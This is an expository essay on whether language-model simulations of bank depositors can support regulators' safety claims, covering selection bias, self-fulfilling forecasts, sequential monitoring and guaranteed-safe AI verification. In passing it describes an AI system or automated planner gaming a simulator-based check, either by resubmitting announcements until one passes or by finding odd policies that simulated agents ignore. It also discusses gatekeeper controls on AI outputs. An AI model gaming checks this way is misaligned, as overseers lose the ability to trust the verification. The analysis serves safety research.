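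Suppose the bank adopts a rule that charges customers a withdrawal fee once 10% of deposits are gone. The fee is meant to discourage a run, but a depositor who hears that 8% is already gone now has a reason to withdraw before the fee applies. A similar rule let American money market funds charge fees or suspend withdrawals once their liquid assets fell below 30% of total assets. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds close to that threshold, and in 2023 regulators removed the link between liquid assets and these restrictions. The forty announcements were all made without a fee, so they contain no example of this reaction.

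Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, measured how badly learned models can fail under a new policy. Xu trained neural networks to predict an economy's next state, using histories simulated by economic models in which households and firms plan ahead. When a new policy moved the economy into states missing from the original data, adding examples from other policies to the training data made errors 10 to 280 times smaller. When the new policy kept the economy within a narrower range, the errors were already small. The economic models supplied both the extra examples and the correct answers, so the result does not show that these models predict real economies. Xu did not test language models.

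Past errors may still be a guide when a policy change is modest. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that past responses remain valid if the change is so small that the public takes a long time to notice it. This could apply to an interest rate slightly higher than usual, but not to a withdrawal fee, which works only if customers know about it. Lucas thought it misleading to rely on slow adjustment, because some changes, such as a tax announced as temporary, alter behaviour immediately.

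### Whether simulated people adapt as real people do

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that language-model agents are less exposed to the Lucas critique than conventional simulated agents, which follow rules that the researcher wrote for the old circumstances. A language-model agent can read a description of the new policy and reason about it.

In one of the paper's experiments, 43 language models played an employer choosing between two applicants for a dishwashing job. One had a year's experience and asked for between $12 and $17 an hour, while the other had none and asked for $13. A minimum wage of $15 raised any lower request to that amount. With the minimum wage in place, the models hired workers with about one month more experience on average, or three months more if the prompt also gave the typical wage. A real experiment in an online labour market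 found a shift in the same direction.

This is weak evidence against the Lucas critique, because the minimum wage narrows the pay gap between the two candidates, and employers could respond to that without forming new expectations. Under a fixed rule, "hire the experienced worker if she costs at most a dollar more", the share of experienced hires across the six wage requests would rise from three in six to five in six, and average experience would rise by four months.

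Manning and Horton provide a better test, since they used 1,500 games that almost certainly nobody had played before. They had built their agents months earlier from a game in which each player asks for 11 to 20 units of money and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. The agents' prompts describe different depths of strategic reasoning. In the average new game, the agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that the same language model gave them without these prompts. The agents also did better than two standard theories of play, by factors of 1.38 and 1.48. Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company whose site hosts such simulations. However, the experiment measured people's first reactions to unfamiliar games, whereas depositors under a new fee would have months to learn from one another.

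Simulated agents may be unable to learn in this way. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) points out that the language model stays fixed throughout a simulation. Agents can remember what happened and revise their plans, but they don't acquire lasting new skills or strategies. If real customers responded to the fee by spreading their savings over several banks, the simulated customers might never do the same.

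The simulator may also lack the channel through which a policy works. Li and Tao warn that if agents only exchange messages, a researcher may have to represent a change in incentives as an instruction in the prompt. Telling simulated depositors that the fee makes them nervous would assume the reaction the simulation is meant to test. Rajan and Ruaño rightly treat the language model's behaviour as their simulated depositors as a starting assumption that still needs validation.

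*LLM Economist* (2025) proposes to reduce the problem by letting simulated citizens vote from time to time on who sets their taxes, so that the rules change with the economy. But the votes determine only which policies the simulator tries. They don't make simulated workers react to a new tax more like real workers do.

Language models can also misjudge real policies when asked directly about their effects. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published policy evaluations, asking what effect each policy had. In one, day-care centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups increased, because parents began to treat them as a service they could pay for. The models got this right in only 39% of attempts. Overall, GPT-5.2 was correct 96.3% of the time and the other three between 68% and 80%. Taking the majority answer from ten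 attempts raised average accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because a model that was wrong usually gave the same wrong answer again.

He attributes the failures to counterintuitive findings. That explanation is doubtful, because on questions that asked for the direction of an effect, accuracy was almost the same for intuitive findings (68.2%) and counterintuitive ones (69%). The 40 studies were also prominent enough to be in the training data, so even the 96.3% result is little evidence about a policy that nobody has tried.

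A simulation that matched a group's past behavior may still be wrong about its behavior under a new rule. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in repeated games on a network, where each player decides whether to cooperate with others. The simulated groups resembled the human ones in overall cooperation, but the individual players behaved differently. Those individual differences might no longer cancel out if the rule changed.

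Correcting the simulator with human data helps if the correction still applies to the new policy. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) found that, in an archive of headline experiments from the website Upworthy, raw language-model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people. If a new headline raised the real share of clicks by 10 points, the simulated increase would be about 4 points. A flexible correction learned from human responses closed the gap.

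The correction depends on two conditions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once we know a person's characteristics and simulated response, knowing which version they saw doesn't help us predict their real response. Comparability means that the relationship between simulated and real responses stays the same in the new application. A fee notice violates surrogacy if it frightens real depositors while simulated ones treat it as a minor cost, because two similar customers with the same simulated response would behave differently depending on whether they saw the notice. Persson and colleagues provide a test of surrogacy for experiments with human results, but conclude that the effect of a new intervention generally can't be verified without human outcomes.

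Language-model agents may well guess the effects of a new rule better than agents that follow fixed rules. But the regulator measured her 9-point bound without a fee, and none of these results shows that the bound still holds with a fee.

### Choosing the policy with the best score

Now suppose that the regulator uses her simulator to choose among 50 policies and scores each by how far it reduces withdrawals. All 50 are in fact equally good. The simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The policy with the highest score is then the one with the most favourable error, and on average it looks about 11 points better than it is. Smith and Winkler called this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. It grows with the number of policies she tries:

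| Policies tried | Average overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3 points |

The overestimate is smaller if neighbouring policies share the same errors, as two nearly identical fees probably would.

An error bound for a randomly chosen policy gives little protection here. With these errors, a one-sided 95% bound is 8.2 points. Since all 50 policies are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error, and the chance that its error exceeds the bound is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. To be 95% confident in all 50 bounds at once, the regulator could allow each only a 0.1% chance of failure. The counting rule would then require at least 999 past scenarios. The guarantee from Manning and Horton has the same limitation, because it covers the average over randomly drawn games, while a planner looks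 for an extreme one.

If the policies do differ, searching is still useful. Suppose their true effects also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-scoring of the 50 then looks 16 points better than average but is actually about 8 points better. The regulator could correct for this by halving each score's distance from the average, but she would need to know how large the simulator's errors are for policies of this kind. If the true effects had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the winner would look more than 11 points better than average but be only 0.4 points better.

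Simulating each policy more times reduces only the sampling error, so the regulator would still be ranking the policies by their effects on simulated depositors.

Automated planners can search much further than a person with a list of 50. *LLM Economist* has a language model search for tax policies inside a simulation and proposes this method for testing fiscal policy before anyone uses it. Such a planner keeps any change that raises the score, whether the improvement is real or comes from an error. Real improvements run out because withdrawals can't fall below zero. If the planner then tries stranger policies, it reaches cases that nobody has compared with reality. For example, it might find a fee that changes every hour, which simulated depositors fail to keep track of and therefore ignore.

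The same thing can happen when researchers tune the simulator. In an experiment Manning and Horton describe, people divide $20 with a stranger. A prompt that tells the agent to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 may match the human results perfectly, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. If the regulator adjusts her prompts until the simulator fits the 40 past announcements, the errors on those 40 will be too small to use as a bound. She has to keep some announcements out of the tuning and measure the errors on those.

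The best way to estimate the chosen policy's effect is to use real data that played no part in the choice. Suppose a random half of 800 customers see the winning fee notice and the other half see the current terms. The difference between the two groups' answers is an unbiased estimate of the notice's effect on what customers say they would do, however many notices the planner tried. If she instead surveys customers about all 50 notices and picks the one with the best result, the selection bias returns.

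Even a small amount of such data can be better than the simulator. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) examined studies of health programmes that decide which action to take next to change a person's behaviour. Between 40 and 200 real observations of each action were enough to predict responses better than human raters or any language model tested.

Recorded histories can sometimes help as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method by Buesing and colleagues that infers which chance events would explain a recorded history, then replays those events under a different policy. In a small grid world, the method's error fell steadily as the amount of data grew, while an ordinary simulation's error stopped falling because the model was wrong. But the replay needs a correct account of causes, and several accounts can fit the same data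 yet differ on what would have happened.

None of this gives the regulator much new evidence about mass withdrawals themselves. If it tried the fee at 20 banks and none had a mass withdrawal, it could rule out only mass-withdrawal rates above 14%.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to illustrate the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. Suppose the regulator publishes a probability $f$ of mass withdrawals, and the real probability then becomes

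$$p(f) = 0.5\% + 0.8f$$

If she publishes 1.2%, the real probability is about 1.5%. If she then corrects her forecast to 1.5%, the real probability rises to 1.7%. Repeated corrections converge on 2.5%, the only forecast that matches the real probability once she has published it. If depositors reacted more strongly, so that each percentage point in her forecast added 1.2 points to the real probability instead of 0.8, each correction would be larger than the last and the forecast would keep rising.

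Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, showed in 1954 that at least one forecast will still be correct after it is published if the outcome changes continuously with the published figure. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning in 2020 under the name "performative prediction". They call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that appear after people start using it. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the predictions change the data little enough.

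A stable forecast isn't necessarily the best one to publish. In the example, a forecast of 2.5% is accurate, but publishing 0% would reduce the real probability of a mass withdrawal from 2.5% to 0.5%. Publishing 0% would also give a better average score, measured by the squared difference between forecast and outcome (0.005 compared with 0.024, where lower is better). A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has a reason to publish a forecast that is reassuring but false.

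Acting on an unpublished forecast also changes outcomes. Suppose the regulator lends cash to every bank with a forecast above 5%, and the loans prevent most of the runs. Her records will show high forecasts followed by calm. If she recalibrates the simulator on these records without accounting for the loans, it will rate such banks as safe and she will stop lending to them. She can at least record every intervention and simulate it along with the announcement. If she lets banks test draft announcements on her simulator, they will choose the wording with the best score, so her forecasts will have the selection bias even though she didn't search for the wording herself.

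To account for the effect of publication, she could put the published figure into the simulated depositors' prompts and look for a figure that stays accurate after they see it. The answer would depend on how simulated people react to official forecasts, which her 40 past cases don't show. In 2021, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proposed learning the reaction by releasing different predictions, observing the results and choosing the best prediction. An online shop can do this with its recommendations, but a regulator could hardly do the same, because it would have to publish false risk figures that might cause banks to fail.

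### Monitoring after deployment

Once the simulator is in use, the regulator can compare its predictions with what happens. Suppose it has implied at most a 2% chance of a mass withdrawal after each new announcement. She can use Wald's sequential test again, this time comparing a real rate of 6% with the claimed 2% and stopping only to raise an alarm. Her running score starts at 1. Each mass withdrawal multiplies it by 0.06/0.02 = 3, and each announcement without one multiplies it by 0.94/0.98 ≈ 0.96.

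If the chance of a mass withdrawal never exceeds 2%, whatever has happened before, the score doesn't grow on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the regulator can check it after every announcement, for as many years as she likes, and raise the alarm if it reaches 20. Three mass withdrawals in the first ten announcements would be enough to trigger the alarm.

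Usually the alarm takes far longer. The table shows averages when the factors match the real rate, which is about the best case.

| Claimed rate | Real rate | Announcements before the alarm | Mass withdrawals among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | about 130 | 8 |
| 2% | 3% | about 1,400 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 2,600 | 8 |

If 40 announcements take three years, 130 take almost ten. To detect a rate three times the claimed one, the test needs about eight mass withdrawals, however rare they are, so the rarer the event, the longer the wait. By then the regulator will probably have replaced the language model, and the new simulator will need its own record.

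She can detect some errors sooner by monitoring ordinary outcomes. If the simulator is right, half of real withdrawals should be above its median prediction. If 80% are above it, a similar test detects the error after about 17 announcements, or 15 months. But this test would not detect the error if the simulator is right about typical withdrawals and wrong about how often a panic occurs.

Waiting for an alarm is reasonable when each mistake is small and the regulator can reverse the policy. With a bank run, the evidence is the harm itself. She could abandon the policy after the first mass withdrawal instead of the eighth, but even if the claimed 2% were correct, she would have a 93% chance of abandoning it within 130 announcements. Starting with a few small banks would limit the damage, although they may not behave like large ones. If even one mass withdrawal is unacceptable, she needs a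 sufficient bound before she adopts the policy, because monitoring outcomes afterwards can't prevent the first one.

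## Whether such a simulator can support a guaranteed-safe AI design

"Guaranteed safe" AI is a proposal to require a sufficient bound before an AI system acts. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues requires a world model that predicts how the system's outputs would affect the world, a safety specification that defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how reliably the system meets the specification within the world model. No output takes effect until the verifier has approved it.

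Suppose the bank has an AI system write its announcement and set its withdrawal terms. The regulator's simulator could serve as the world model. The specification would be that the probability of mass withdrawals is at most 2%, and the verifier would check this using her 1,000 runs and the exact binomial limit. The bank would publish only an announcement and terms that passed this check.

### Where the bank simulator ranks

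Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would give if someone could build it. The right-hand column applies their levels to the bank.

| Level | World model | Version for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data | An AI system trained on past announcements |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Depositors and a game master played by language models |
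| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test against established scientific models | A program that proposes many formulas for withdrawals and gives enough weight to those economists already use |
| 3 | Probabilistic cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | A formula for withdrawals that banking specialists have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | None, since nobody can derive depositors' decisions from physics |
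| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | Software that never pays out over 20% of deposits within 30 days |

The regulator's simulator is at Level 1, apart from the code that tracks the balances. Dalrymple and colleagues allow rigorous models of the engineered parts to be combined with weaker models of the social parts. The software in the last row satisfies the regulator's property perfectly by locking customers out of their money, so a high level is of little use if the specification leaves out something that matters.

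A language model can also be used to write the world model instead of acting in it. It might propose that each remaining customer leaves on day $t$ with probability

$$h_t = 0.1\% + 0.2\,w_{t-1}$$

where $w_{t-1}$ is the share of deposits withdrawn by the day before. A specialist can see at once that this formula treats insured and uninsured customers alike, and can object. Nobody can find the same mistake by reading a language model's billions of parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues put probabilistic programs written by language models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them, and expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

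Automatic checks can't replace the audit. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program written by a language model if it runs properly and never breaks declared rules, such as a ban on negative balances. When a small, 3-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, but none was right in every case.

The verifier has its own scale, from 0 to 10. The lower levels consist of tests, including automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. At Levels 6 and 7, the verifier samples in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much a finite run has covered. A Level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and at Level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need Level 8 or higher, although their definition of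 guaranteed-safe AI also allows guarantees that hold only in the long run.

Statistical model checking fits best at Level 8. The match is loose because the regulator's 1,000 runs visit a negligible part of the simulator's $2^{300}$ or more states, and her formula limits a probability instead of measuring coverage. The method falls short of Level 9 because her limit has a 5% chance of being too low. The weak part of her design is the world model rather than this 5%, which she could easily reduce. If 1.2% of runs continued to have the property, roughly 6,000 runs would support "at most 2%" with a one-in-a-million chance of error.

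### Proofs about a model

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI accept their critics' starting premise that a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, quotes Andrew Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander in her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Engineers had formally verified that the lander's onboard software would run as designed, but this did not guarantee that the lander would reach the surface safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

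Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather list the possible threats and ask directly why each would or wouldn't cause harm. He maintains a popular software-testing tool and considers formal verification one useful method among several.

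Ammann replies that the model has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything the world might do, and possibly much that the world never does, so it doesn't have to match reality closely. For example, a model can correctly put a machine's temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. The drawback is that such models cause false alarms. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any combination could let it in. This would avoid simulating a whole human body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

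She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least states them. That helps, because the regulator's colleague can dispute a written assumption. But it doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds, since somebody still has to show that the real behaviour lies within the limits.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems can become dangerous, accurate world models must be possible, because a system that reliably carries out complicated plans must predict the world well. But such a system might predict people in ways no human could audit. They acknowledge this tension, and doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest leaving human choices open, so the verifier must check that the specification holds for every behaviour in a stated set.

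Dickson also doubts that AI will make the approach practical in time, because he expects it to help more with the proofs than with the models and specifications. Recent progress fits that expectation. Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove that the encryption code of the messaging app Signal does what it should. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote over six million lines of proof and flagged about 1% of the code for people to review. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the project took four weeks and that the proof correctly failed when the researchers tried older versions with known security flaws. Cryptographers can state exactly what encryption code must do, but nobody can write a comparable specification of how a depositor responds to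 bad news.

### Leaving depositors' choices open

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all the ways in which the model allows customers to behave, and let $P_\pi(\varphi)$ be the probability of mass withdrawals if they behave in the way $\pi$. If the real behaviour is somewhere in the set, then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le \max_{\pi \in \Pi} P_\pi(\varphi)$$

The regulator doesn't need to know which behaviour is the real one, only that the set includes it. (She also has to get the rest of the model right, such as the bank's rules.)

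In the simplest version, each remaining customer leaves with probability at most $h$ on any day, whatever has happened so far, including what other customers have done that day. Within this limit, customers can copy each other, change their minds or respond to rumours. The worst case is that every remaining customer leaves with probability exactly $h$ each day, because lowering anyone's probability can't make it more likely that at least 61 of the 300 leave. Each customer then leaves within the month with probability $1-(1-h)^{30}$, and the binomial distribution gives the probability that at least 61 leave.

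With a limit of 0.5% a day, the chance of mass withdrawals is at most about 0.2%. With 0.6% it could be 5%, and with 1% it could be 99%. The claim "at most 2%" therefore requires a daily limit below about 0.57% that holds even during a panic, when real customers would surely exceed it. A limit high enough to cover a panic would make the guarantee useless, because the model would then allow mass withdrawals almost every time.

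The regulator can try to model calm days separately from panics. Suppose each customer has at most a 0.3% chance of leaving on a calm day, but the model puts no limit on what customers do once alarming news appears. Mass withdrawals are practically impossible without such news, so almost all the risk comes from the news. Keeping that risk to 2% for the month requires the chance of alarming news to be at most about 0.067% a day.

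Suppose no alarming news appeared at any of the 40 banks in her record. That gives her 1,200 days without an alarm and, if the days are independent, a 95% upper limit of 0.25% on the daily chance of one. Over 30 days the limit comes to 7.2%, the same as she got earlier by counting banks without mass withdrawals. She would again need 149 banks to lower it to 2%. With overapproximation, she doesn't have to predict what customers do in a panic, but she has no more evidence about how often panics start.

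A supervisor can sometimes avoid assumptions about customers' psychology. If 240 of the 300 customers had fixed-term accounts that the bank's software kept locked for 90 days, no more than 60 customers, or 20%, could leave during that time. This guarantee depends on contracts and code, which experts can inspect. If she wants a proof, she might do better to change the bank's rules than to improve the simulated customers.

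Ammann concedes in her reply that the approach suits fields with a solid scientific understanding, such as the control of electrical grids. It is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out reliably over a large group. Depositors' decisions would average out if they were independent, but in a bank run people withdraw their money because others are doing so.

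### Limits taken from simulated people

The regulator might hope to get the limits from her simulated depositors. She could save 1,000 frightening moments from past simulation runs, ask a depositor 100 times at each moment what she would do, and take the highest share of "withdraw" answers at any moment, say 35%, as the limit for a panic.

This limit might not hold even inside the simulator. A sound limit allows no exceptions, but even if none of 1,000 randomly chosen moments exceeds 35%, up to 0.3% of all such moments still could, at 95% confidence. A hundred answers also give only a rough estimate of the share at each moment. More sampling would reduce both problems, but it wouldn't show that real customers stay below 35%.

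Another problem is that an overapproximation has to be wider than reality, while simulated people usually give less varied answers than real people, as the digital twins did. The regulator could widen the simulated range by the largest error in her calibration set, but that would give her another statistical bound rather than a limit without exceptions.

Simulated depositors are more useful for showing that a limit is too narrow. If some of them transfer their savings to relatives at other banks to stay within the insured amount, and the regulator's model has no such option, a specialist can decide whether real customers might do the same and, if so, add it. Ammann recommends using AI systems in a similar way, to find counterexamples to a draft specification. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that the model is complete.

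### A standard for robot simulators

Roboticists have a similar problem, and some have proposed a formal standard. Their world models often generate video predicting what a robot's or car's camera would record after each action, which engineers can use to test driving software without a real road. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers used to test unproven software in a simulator they had built and checked against physics, but now the simulator is unproven as well.

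Such models learn mostly from recordings of ordinary driving, in which few people steer towards a kerb at speed. If the driving software under test does this, the model has to predict the result from very few examples. A bank simulator has the same weakness when predicting the effects of an unfamiliar withdrawal fee.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, L0 to L4, which a simulator has to pass in order. The table adds an equivalent for the bank.

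| Level | Evidence for a driving simulator | Equivalent for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic | Depositors' messages read like those of real customers |
| L1 | Different steering commands produce correspondingly different videos | Withdrawals change when the announcement or the share of insured deposits changes |
| L2 | Reactions are valid under declared conditions and for a declared time, and the simulator refuses other inputs | Simulated withdrawals stay close to real ones for declared types of bank and a declared number of days |
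| L3 | Engineers can tell a fault in the simulator from a fault in the driving software | The regulator can tell whether a panic came from the announcement or from a flaw in the simulator |
| L4 | Success in the simulator predicts success on the road, within the declared conditions | Simulated withdrawals predict real ones, within the declared conditions |

L0 supports no claim about safety. A result counts as evidence about reality only at L2 or above, and only within the declared conditions.

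Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, using 400 clips and eight kinds of manoeuvre. Vista's video was more realistic by the standard measure, scoring 151.3 against Epona's 159.4 (lower is better). But Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips, compared with 33% for Vista and 12.5% expected from guessing. Epona's average distance from the commanded path stayed within half a lane's width for 3.2 seconds, twice as long as Vista's.

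This comparison shows that the more realistic of two simulators can be the worse one for testing. With only two models, it can't show that realism and responsiveness are unrelated in general, and Epona was slightly ahead on a third measure of realism, which concerns the car's path. The L1 test is also lenient, since a model passes if it follows commands significantly more often than chance, and Vista passed despite getting two thirds of the manoeuvres wrong.

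### What social simulation would need

For a bank simulator, L1 should also test that the result doesn't change with irrelevant details of the input. The simulator by Ye and colleagues reacted to bullet points in a persona. A simulator like that would pass the driving test for L1, because its output changes with its input.

L2 is harder to reach here than in driving, where engineers can compare the predictions with the measured motion of many real cars, because the regulator has only 40 past announcements with one outcome each. Oefinger and colleagues base the declared conditions on the training data, but she can't, because the companies behind commercial language models rarely disclose that data in full. She could instead base the conditions on her calibration set and refuse any bank of a type that the set doesn't contain. For the time limit, she could compare real and simulated withdrawals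 day by day and see after how many days they diverge. According to Oefinger and colleagues, even robotics has no general method yet for recognising inputs outside the declared conditions.

For L3, she could take the 12 runs that had mass withdrawals and restart each from a state saved just before the panic, several times with the game master free to invent news and several times with it barred from doing so. If the panic usually returns in the first case and rarely in the second, the invented news probably caused it. She would still have to ask whether such news is likely in reality. Oefinger and colleagues want developers to use real failures to learn how to tell the two kinds of fault apart, but they describe such failures as scarce in their own field, and comparable bank failures are even rarer.

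L4 needs a stricter test than the one Oefinger and colleagues ask for, which is a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes. Such a correlation is enough to decide which of two driving programs is better, but a claim about a probability or an amount requires a bound on the error in that quantity. In the example of the four bank statements, a simulator with a perfect correlation still got the probability of mass withdrawals badly wrong.

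Oefinger and colleagues present their scheme as a first proposal and have not yet shown that the levels are sufficient or in the right order. The regulator can already use the scheme to describe her evidence. Her simulator may pass L0 and L1. The 40 past announcements give her part of the evidence she needs for L2 and L4, for withdrawals over 30 days, but she has almost none for L3.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

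The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA (unrelated to the car-testing system of the same name). Dalrymple directed the programme at first, and it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

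The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw little value in paying a separate team to develop AI for the programme's tools. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and expanded the work on the tools. Dalrymple later became the programme's technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and Ammann now directs the programme.

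Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* details the revised plan of May 2026, which moves £18 million from machine learning to the tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. The plan also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The plan includes models of society, but with a more modest aim. For fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, Ammann writes that researchers may need to shift their target "from correctness to consistency". For the bank, consistency could mean that every withdrawal appears in both the customer's and the bank's accounts, and that the assumptions about depositors don't contradict one another or the available data. A program can check much of this and would catch real mistakes. But a consistent model can still be wrong about how many customers will leave. The programme's plan therefore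 gives little reason to expect a proof about depositors' behaviour soon.

### A claim the regulator could defend

The regulator can still make a useful claim if she relies on measured errors instead of a proof. She already has a 17% limit on withdrawals, which allows 9 percentage points for the simulator's error. She should state the earlier certificate about the simulator separately, so that nobody mistakes its 2% for a fact about the bank.

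The claim also needs an end date, because banks, customers and language models all change. Forty announcements in three years are about 13 a year. If nothing has changed, the largest error among the old and new cases together is equally likely to be any of the 53, so there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the next 13 errors exceeds 9 points. The chance that two or more do is

$$\frac{13}{53}\times\frac{12}{52} \approx 6\%$$

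If she withdrew the claim after one miss, she would abandon a good claim about one year in four, so two misses are a better reason to withdraw it.

The scope has to exclude announcements chosen by testing drafts on the simulator, since the winning draft may have scored well because of the simulator's errors. This rules out the design from the start of this section if the AI system can keep submitting announcements until one passes. A system avoids this problem if it gets only one attempt and has never trained on the simulator, but its announcement must still resemble the 40 that banks wrote in the past.

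| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The analyst archived configuration C (language models and versions, prompts, agent profiles, rules and software settings) and fixed it before simulating any bank in the calibration set. She ran C 1,000 times for each bank. |
| Property | Customers will withdraw at most 17% of deposits within 30 days of the announcement. This is the simulated average of 8% plus 9 points for error. |
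| Confidence | If the announcement comes from the same population as the calibration set, the chance that withdrawals exceed the limit is at most 1 in 41, or 2.4%. This is an average over possible calibration sets and over banks of this class. The chance for this particular bank may be higher. |
| Calibration set | The set contains all 40 announcements of comparable losses, by banks of similar size and with a similar share of insured deposits, since the language models' training cutoff. The analyst used none of them to adjust C. The largest underestimate was 9 points. |
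| Scope | The claim covers one announcement, which the bank wrote without using the simulator, under the present deposit insurance and without a withdrawal fee. It doesn't cover types of bank missing from the calibration set, or cases where the regulator publishes her forecast or lends to the bank because of it. |
| Expiry | The claim expires after 12 months. It expires earlier if anyone changes C, if the insurance rules or withdrawal terms change, or if real withdrawals exceed the simulated average by over 9 points at two further banks. |
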